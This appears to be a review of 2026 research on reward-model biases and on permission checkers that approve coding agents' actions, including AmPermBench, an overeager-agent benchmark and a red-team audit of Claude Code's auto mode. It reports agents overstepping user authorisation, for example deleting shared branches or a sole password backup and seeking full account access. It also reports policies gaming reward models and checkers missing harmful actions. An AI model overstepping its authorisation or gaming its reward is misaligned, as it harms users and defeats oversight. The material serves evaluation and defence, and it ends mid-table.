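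The models also relied more on length and compliance for unseen comparisons than for ones in their training data. They had memorised exceptions, such as a person preferring a one-word answer or a refusal, but applied the general rule to new cases. The pattern held on average across retrained copies, which is good evidence that the models had learned surface features.

The models did most of their memorising on easy comparisons, where people strongly preferred one answer, which helps explain why they did not learn the exceptions better. The training loss rewards memorising easy comparisons, since widening a correct score gap from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing the ranking.

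The main experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, and a smaller repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are correlations, and the held-out comparisons came from the same datasets as the training data. The results show which rules a model applies to new but familiar cases, and only suggest what it would do with stranger ones.

### Biases that a simple correction can remove

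*One Bias After Another* applied the last test in the table to five reward models. For each bias, the researchers averaged the model's final activations over texts with the feature and over texts without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activation h of every answer:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, removing the direction (1, 0) from an activation of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the final scoring layer is linear, the correction adds a penalty or bonus to the score in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. It can therefore work well only if that direction carries little useful information.

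| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest favoured long correct answers, and several newer ones penalised them | Much smaller |
| Stated uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included a hedge | Much smaller |
| Position in a list of options | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct answer | Smaller in three models |
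| Agreement with the user | Chose the user's wrong answer for 24% to 63% of questions they could otherwise answer | No reduction without a cost elsewhere |
| Style of particular chatbots | Scores correlated with style, by up to 0.4 for some chatbots | Classed as resistant |

Earlier work had found the biases involving length, uncertainty and agreement, but the other two were new for reward models. The newer models penalised long answers, probably because of training meant to remove the preference for them. A test that looked only for that preference would have missed the penalty.

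Agreement is harder to remove because a good reward model should favour the answer that agrees when the user's suggestion is correct. The same problem appeared with confidence statements. Removing them at full strength raised the correlation between one model's preferred confidence level and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another model's from 0.35 to 0.13.

The corrections for length, uncertainty and position together reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. A bias can therefore be easy to measure and remove even if it barely reduced accuracy on a particular task.

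### Inspecting features inside the model

A single direction may mix several features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them by rebuilding each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned features. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of six layers. The author looked for features that strongly affected the score, guessed what they represented and wrote new answers to test those guesses.

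One feature responded to "No problem" after "Thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score. Removing the relevant features lowered these scores, but usually not to their original level, so the features usually explained only part of the error. A commenter asked whether simply reading high-scoring answers would have revealed the same preferences. The post had no comparison that could settle this.

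In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the method to repair a reward model. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that were consistently stronger in the formatted version. They then set ten of these features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most of the strongest candidates were in the second to fourth of the network's 32 layers, where models tend to represent the visible form of text.

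When six reward models could no longer use formatting as a shortcut, their average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 percentage points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting. Accuracy fell by 1 point where the formatting was identical, and by 5.1 points on the easy comparisons, where the right answer had the better formatting. The models' original accuracy on the easy comparisons had therefore depended partly on formatting.

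Using features found in one reward model also raised accuracy on hard comparisons in five others built on the same language model, but it lowered accuracy on easy comparisons more than in the first model. In one of the five, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard comparisons and fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy ones. The models apparently represented formatting in similar ways but used it differently in their scores, so knowing that a model contains a feature is not enough to predict the model's errors.

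Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers, which reduced overall accuracy almost to chance. They conclude that the features must be separated first. But the failure of this cruder method does not show that every simple correction would fail. It subtracted the same amount from every answer at several layers, whereas *One Bias After Another* removed only the part of each answer's final activation that lay along the direction.

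### A bias that accompanies better answers

All these methods test whether a reward model favours a feature, but *Alignment Tampering* shows why a feature can spread even when the reward model does not favour it. The study trained a chatbot to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that did not. Because the word appeared in the better answers, best-of-n selection spread it even with reward models that scored answers containing it lower in matched pairs.

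The difference between the average scores of answers with and without a feature has two parts:

total gap = effect of the feature on answers that have it + how much better those answers would score without it

Suppose that mentioning "AI" lowers an answer's score by 0.3 points, but that the answers mentioning it would otherwise score 1.5 points higher than the rest. Those answers then score 1.2 points higher overall. An audit that changes one feature at a time measures only the 0.3-point penalty, while best-of-n selection responds to the whole 1.2-point gap.

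Other experiments in the paper, with reward models trained on the chatbot's own answers, support this account. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, the share of selected answers containing the word rose from 11.0% with one candidate to 33.2% with 16. The share did not rise when the answers with "AI" were no better.

One-feature tests are still needed, because the total gap alone could make a reward model look biased when it is correctly choosing better answers. But these tests cannot predict how selection will change a policy's outputs, so a developer also has to count how often the feature appears in the selected answers as n grows. If the feature becomes more common without a direct preference for it, the link between the feature and quality lies in the policy, and correcting the reward model would not remove it.

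A link in a reward model's training data can also create a new bias. Researchers added comparisons that linked the word "AI" with quality, making up 5% of the training data, and best-of-n sampling then amplified the word's use. Two training methods meant to resist such shortcuts slowed the word's spread but also limited how much the answers improved. The researchers built the link deliberately and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They produced the same effect with brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation, all of which would matter more than the spread of the word "AI".

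### From wording to conduct

Most of these errors concern how an answer is written, and a model that favours bold text does not necessarily misjudge an unfamiliar plan. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, and found that indifference to style did not make a model good at detecting bad reasoning. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the average score by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 on the Qwen model but by only 0.15 on the Skywork model.

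Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy against each model's scores. When a smaller Skywork model did the scoring, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the policy solved at most 4% of the problems. When Qwen did the scoring, the policy learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so it received a perfect score. The policy was too weak to solve many of these competition problems, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce.

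Rewording the policy's solutions to new problems lowered their average Skywork score from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The earlier test had found that rewording ordinary solutions had almost no effect. That test used a larger version of the model, but the contrast suggests that a preference for certain wording can go undetected until a policy learns to exploit it.

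The effect of errors also depends on whether they are too lenient or too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared step checkers with an exact answer key for small systems of permission rules. Policies exploited checkers that were too lenient, while checkers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. An audit before training predicted which would happen, but the checkers' overall accuracy did not. The largest policy had only 4 billion parameters, and the numerical relationship did not hold in other settings.

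Robot reward models, which score camera images of an attempt against an instruction, come closer to judging conduct. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a case where Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for such judgments, gave full marks while the robot was still holding an object it should have put down. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this kind of error affects training. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts. The table gives the changes in percentage points after training.

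| Reward used for training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back in the images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Overall, Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54% of the time.

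Training with a KL penalty explains why both outcomes became more common. In theory, the best policy gives each attempt y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% do neither. If the first two kinds score 0.7, the rest score 0.1, and β is 0.5, training changes the shares to about 33%, 27% and 40%. Attempts that open the wrong drawer become more common even though they score no higher than successful ones, because they score higher than the attempts they replace.

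Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. The error rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The drawer error also occurred on a physical robot, which failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training with Robometer and 24.2% afterwards.

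The repair in the third row of the table uses knowledge of the task. The researchers redrew the images so that every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place, which meant that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. Kong and colleagues instead trained a second model on the outcomes of a robot's actions and used it to reject risky examples from the policy's training data. This raised success by 1.47 percentage points.

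These studies give direct evidence that models can misjudge conduct, but the evidence is narrow. The step checkers handled mathematics and small rule systems, and the robot models mostly judged short tasks after the robot had attempted them. The main experiments took their reference judgments from answer keys or simulators, not from people objecting to a plan. None of them measured both bias toward bold text and errors about unfamiliar plans in the same model, so they provide no estimate of how well one predicts the other.

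## Stress tests of models that approve an agent's actions, March to August 2026

A permission checker, unlike most robot reward models, has to decide whether to allow an action before it happens and predict whether a particular user would object. Coding agents brought such models into everyday use in 2026.

### From the user's click to a second model

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and argues that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that must be reconfigured for each new capability. They could also turn the prompts off, but then they had no protection.

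In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a permission checker decides in the user's place whether to allow an agent's actions. OpenAI released a similar checker for its agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons similar to Anthropic's: some Codex users had turned off the restrictions, and others had written rules broad enough to let almost any program run.

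Auto mode's checker is a general language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6, that works from written instructions, whereas the Blocker of 2017 learned from one person's decisions about thousands of game frames. The instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversible deletion, and a few exceptions. The checker compares an action with the block rules, then with the exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

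Actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file, skip the checker. It judges the rest in two stages:

1. The checker answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent goes ahead.
2. If the first stage flags the action, the checker looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason so that it can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

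The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of earlier commands. When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the checker became worse at catching the actions it was meant to stop. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked actions that users had clearly requested. With the chosen design, if an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

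### Overeager actions

Auto mode mainly targets overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user allowed. In one example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code repository). The agent also deletes branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example, which Anthropic reported in August, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to get a role with full control of the account.

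An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as believing a shared resource is a test copy. In both cases, the agent's actions look like ordinary problem-solving, so a checker that looks only for signs of hostility would miss them.

### The results of March 2026

Anthropic ran the checker on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real overeager actions. Each of the 52 came from a session in which an employee refused the action or the problem was discovered later.

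| Stages used | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can lift blocks but not add them. It lifted about 95% of the mistaken blocks and about 11% of the correct ones. The Blocker controlled the same trade-off with a numerical threshold instead of a second round of reasoning.

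A false-block rate of 0.4% still matters in long sessions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken block in 200 ordinary actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. A mistaken block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent looks for another route.

The checker also missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send confidential data elsewhere. The real overeager actions were therefore harder to catch than the generated leaks, although the two sets also involve different kinds of danger.

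### What a sample of 52 can establish

A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses out of 52. (The first-stage figure of 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074

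or roughly 9% to 30%. The sample therefore fits a checker that misses one overeager action in eleven, and also one that misses almost one in three. Each case moves the measured rate by nearly two percentage points, so a repair that fixed three of the nine misses would lower it to about 12%, well within the same interval. Narrowing the uncertainty to about five points either way would take roughly 217 cases. The false-block rate is much more certain. Forty blocks in 10,000 actions give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

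Anthropic explains that the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record and label it. Saunders and colleagues had the same problem with trained agents in Pong.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The set includes overeager actions only if someone noticed them, and actions that employees miss may also be harder for a checker to catch. If so, the true miss rate is higher than the rate measured on this sample.

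### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but treated a loosely related request as consent. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the checker accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In another, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the checker extended that approval to the new one.

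In these misses, the checker recognised the unfamiliar kind of harm but misjudged how much the user's words authorised. The pattern resembles reward models' reliance on surface features, since words that sound like permission usually accompany permission. But Anthropic did not test whether adding or removing such words changed the verdict, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under Anthropic's documentation as of November, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers only one action.

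### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode from outside the company in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, made up of 32 wordings for each of four kinds of routine maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting old stored files. The wordings vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items it covers, and whether mistakes would have a low or high impact. For example, one names a single job to cancel, while another mentions only "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers.

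Each task has a fixed list of items that the agent may change. This list serves as the reference judgment, so an action that affects anything else is unauthorised. Claude Opus compared every action with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed verdicts would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Across the tasks, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%, adjusted for correlation between actions in the same task). It blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 19.8%.

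Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones, so a block was almost no evidence that the user hadn't authorised the action.

| Impact of a mistake | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 67 (12%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| High | 19 of 75 (25%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

When the stakes were higher, the checker blocked both authorised and unauthorised actions more often. It seems to have judged how dangerous an action looked without working out whether the user had allowed it, which fits Anthropic's explanation for the real misses. The figures for authorised actions may exaggerate the effect, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked group of restarts one at a time, and each retry counted as another block.

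Ji and colleagues suspected that the checker also treated broad requests as a warning sign. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the request was broadest. The evidence for this is weaker. The intervals for the two rates overlap (83.3–100% and 65.6–88.9%), although the paper describes them as separate. Among job cancellations alone, the miss rate fell from 57% to 46% and then rose to 58% as requests became broader.

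Auto mode made little difference to the outcomes. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks with the prompts off and no checker, and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of about four tasks. The improvement came from the service-restart tasks, while safe completions of the file-deletion tasks fell slightly.

### Why one test found 17% and the other 81%

Chance cannot account for the gap, since one interval ends at 30% and the other starts at 74%. Part of the gap arises because some of the agent's actions in AmPermBench never reached the checker, so auto mode allowed them automatically. The checker allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did judge, or 70.3%. The unchecked actions therefore explain about 11 percentage points of the gap, leaving most of it unexplained.

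The choice of cases matters more. Anthropic's 52 actions were occasional oversteps in ordinary work, each conspicuous enough for someone to object. AmPermBench puts forbidden items next to permitted ones, such as two jobs whose names differ only in the last letter. The checker does not see the output of earlier commands, which may be the only place that shows who owns each job.

The mix of tasks also affects the overall miss rate. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without them, the miss rate would have been 64% (37 of 58).

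The two tests also define an error slightly differently. In Anthropic's set, the reference judgment came from people who had seen the action and its circumstances, while in AmPermBench it came from a list of permitted items. The broadest wording of the AmPermBench request omits the word "my", but the list still permits only the user's own items, so someone who had read only the request might allow the same actions as the checker did. Yang, Zhou and colleagues later found that most such labels in their own rerun depended on rules the checker had never received (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

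Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's. The 81% measures performance on requests designed to be hard, and it doesn't show how common such requests are. It does quantify a weakness that Anthropic acknowledged at launch, when it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the checker might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous.

OpenAI's figures also depend on the reference judgment. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the Codex checker refused 90.3% of generated overeager cases. To measure how often it blocked actions unnecessarily, they ran it on actions that users had approved, and it approved 99.1%. This test treats users' approvals as correct, although their unreliability was one of the reasons for replacing them with a checker. If users approved some of those actions carelessly, a checker that refused those actions would have scored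 worse.

### A supply of test cases

Larger tests need more overeager actions than real sessions supply. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, published a benchmark in May that can generate them. It has 500 scenarios covering 24 types of overeager behaviour. If A is the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, an action is overeager when

the action is not in A, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive

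An unauthorised plan that the agent never carries out does not count. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only backup of a set of passwords and keys. Three of the four agents shown in the paper's example deleted the backup.

Before accepting a scenario, the researchers ran three scripted agents on it, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They wrote T for the set of violations that an agent commits and required

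T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

It also had to be possible to complete the scenario without any violation. These checks remove tasks on which careful and careless agents would get the same result.

Qu and colleagues then ran about 7,500 trials on four coding agents without a permission checker, so their percentages measure how often agents overstep, not how often a checker would miss it. Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of trials when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 1.1% with the same model.

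A rate of 27.7% gives about 139 trials with an overeager action, nearly three times as many as Anthropic had. If a checker missed 17% of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate would narrow to about 12% to 24%. Someone would first have to remove the wrongly flagged trials. A person who reviewed a sample of 50 trials found that the benchmark's automatic rules had flagged every overeager one, but only 76% of the flagged trials were overeager. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

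The wording of the request affects how many cases of overstepping a tester will collect. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running on GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user permitted, but it overstepped in 17.1% of trials without that passage. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the passage and 15.8% without it. The effect on GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger benchmark, where many other features of the scenarios also varied.

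In July, some of the AmPermBench researchers produced another source of cases, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It includes 32 versions of a request for each of 69 operations, 2,208 in all. The operations are based on documented incidents, security flaws or the known behaviour of tools. With confirmation switched off, the agents acted on the wrong item or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the trials in which they acted. Hints that a mistake would have wide consequences hardly made them less likely to act. In such cases, the checker would be the only safeguard against harm from a wrong guess.

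### Find, fix and retest

A developer who corrects a checker on a set of test cases can no longer use those cases to find out whether the correction works more widely. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, dealt with this in a two-week audit of auto mode by keeping some of its cases secret. The audit, which Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes, had three steps:

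1. Find: Apollo inserted generated harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and identified those that the checker allowed. The cases covered general failures, leaks of data and threats to safety measures.
2. Fix: Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the missed cases with recommendations. Anthropic changed the checker, mainly by supplying more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.
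3. Retest: Apollo ran the changed checker on a held-out set that Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic reported in August that the changed checker caught about half of the held-out cases it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If m is the miss rate before the repair, those two effects make the new rate

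0.5m + 0.02(1 − m)

Suppose the held-out set had 1,000 cases and the checker's miss rate on it also started at 12%. The checker would have missed 120 cases and caught 880. The repair would fix 60 of the misses and lose about 18 of the catches, leaving 78 misses, or 7.8%. Only about 2% of the catches are lost, but there are so many more catches than misses that the losses cancel nearly a third of the gain. If the starting miss rate were below about 4%, the same two rates would make the checker worse. A developer therefore has to retest the cases that a checker already handles, and this becomes more important as the checker improves.

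The held-out result is good evidence that the repair works beyond the cases Apollo had shared. This may be partly because the repair supplies facts about the surroundings, and each fact can help with every action for which it matters. A rule against one particular command would miss the next variant, as in Armstrong's example of banning broken vases one colour at a time. For example, Claude Code now looks for unsaved changes before a command that might discard them, and passes the result to the checker. The program itself supplies this information, so the checker does not have to rely on the agent's account.

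But the audit tests only a limited kind of generalisation. The same team made both sets in the same period, so the held-out cases were new examples of broadly familiar problems. When researchers tested adversarially retrained reward models with several attacks, the protection carried over to some attacks but hardly at all to others. A comparable test of auto mode would need cases from another team with different ideas about what might go wrong.

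The improvement is also hard to interpret. Anthropic does not report the number of cases, so the uncertainty around 12% and 7% is unknown. It also does not report the false-block rate before and after the repair, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions in general. The loss of earlier catches suggests that the checker did not only become stricter, but a language model can also change its verdict when it judges the same case twice.

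Anthropic cautions that the cases were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in real use. In the error found in March, the checker recognised a danger but misread a helpful agent's instructions as consent. A lower miss rate on deliberately harmful actions does not show that the checker had become better at judging consent. Apollo Research listed judging consent among the problems that developers of such checkers still face, asking what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for hours or days.

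Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August, citing the audit and a comparison with human reviewers. It still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

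## Whether the human, the model or the instruction was at fault, August to November 2026

A permission checker gives a false approval when it allows an action that people would reject, but people at work rarely reject anything. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. A checker that allowed every action would therefore match users' recorded decisions 97% of the time.

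The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic sees this gap as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. Most prompts concern routine commands, however, which may also explain the gap, and users may reject a harmless plan because it takes the wrong approach. Still, many users do not want to judge commands one at a time. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

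### What 1,053 testers let through

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's checker on the same commands.

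| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of disagreements, and the other two counts can be found by subtraction. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker stopped 89%. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have stopped 89.6%, only six more commands than the checker alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, so the commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but noted that the checker still let through 11%.

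Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where approving a destructive command put none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But people at work see prompts for months, which could make them less careful than the testers. The experiment shows that people who are not looking for danger often approve dangerous commands, but 13.6% is not an estimate of how often users refuse them in their own projects. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker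 refused, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic analysed real sessions, where users had real stakes in the outcome. The sessions were from May and June and had been flagged by its safety systems. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if each mode produced 12 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 200 manual sessions and 500 auto-mode ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%.

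### When people know what to look for

People catch many more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, roughly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The comparison is rough because the commands and participants differed, but it suggests that many of the testers missed threats through inattention rather than lack of knowledge.

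This vigilance also led to false alarms. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

Players also missed threats with familiar names. They approved a command to run a script called "analyze" 65% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Another command had no single right answer because it displayed a settings file where some developers keep passwords or access keys and others keep nothing secret. 46% of players approved it.

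### A click and a considered judgment

An approval model could predict what a person will click, or what the person would decide with enough time and the relevant facts. A model that perfectly predicted the clicks of Anthropic's testers would allow 86% of the dangerous commands. The considered judgment is therefore the better target for a model meant to protect the user, and it was the target in Christiano's 2014 essay. But developers have far less data on it, because software records millions of clicks and very few considered judgments.

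Reviewers' decisions can change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months. The reviewers may have grown careless, or the agents' code may have improved; Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. Either way, a model trained on the later reviews would learn a more lenient standard than one trained on the earlier ones.

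More thought does not help if the reviewer checks the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects, partly because they ran only generic checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Users who reject 39% of plans may be judging them carefully, but their approval of a plan is weak evidence about the individual commands that carry it out.

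The agent can also influence a considered judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked on a policy question with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

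Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not mistaken to follow the agent. But a model trained on their decisions would learn the agent's randomly assigned preferences as if they were the analysts' own. An auditor who wants an independent reference judgment should therefore collect it before the person giving it reads the agent's case. Auto mode's checker is similarly protected because it does not receive the agent's explanations.

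### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge poorly when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

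One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
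| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among participants with rules than among those who judged every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automatic review was smaller and was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

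Participants chose "ask", which left the decision for later, for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when asked. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were shown, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything and 46% under automatic review. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts for it. But 60% of all unrequested actions in the rules group went ahead, so selection cannot explain the whole difference. The experiment does not show why these participants were more willing to approve.

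Under automatic review, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. According to Yan's answer key, the model made no false approvals, but the design blocked only 54% of these actions.

Whether all of those approvals were mistakes depends on the standard. Yan distinguishes what the task authorised from what the participant personally wanted. No task called for phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 84% to 100% of the participants asked about it approved the call. Reading private messages was more divisive, with approval between 35% and 74%. The answer key counts both actions as overreach, but approving the phone call is hardly a false approval if that means approving something people would reject.

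The simulation put no real money or messages at risk, so participants may have approved actions they would refuse in real life. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the original random assignment. Among the people recruited before then, the rules group did slightly worse than it did overall, and its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 25 points lower than that of the group that judged everything.

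### Three checkers and rules that nobody stated

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues studied how much of a checker's miss rate comes from the instructions it receives. They ran three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the 128 tasks of AmPermBench. They used the benchmark's lists of permitted items as the answer key and counted any action outside them as out of scope.

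| Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
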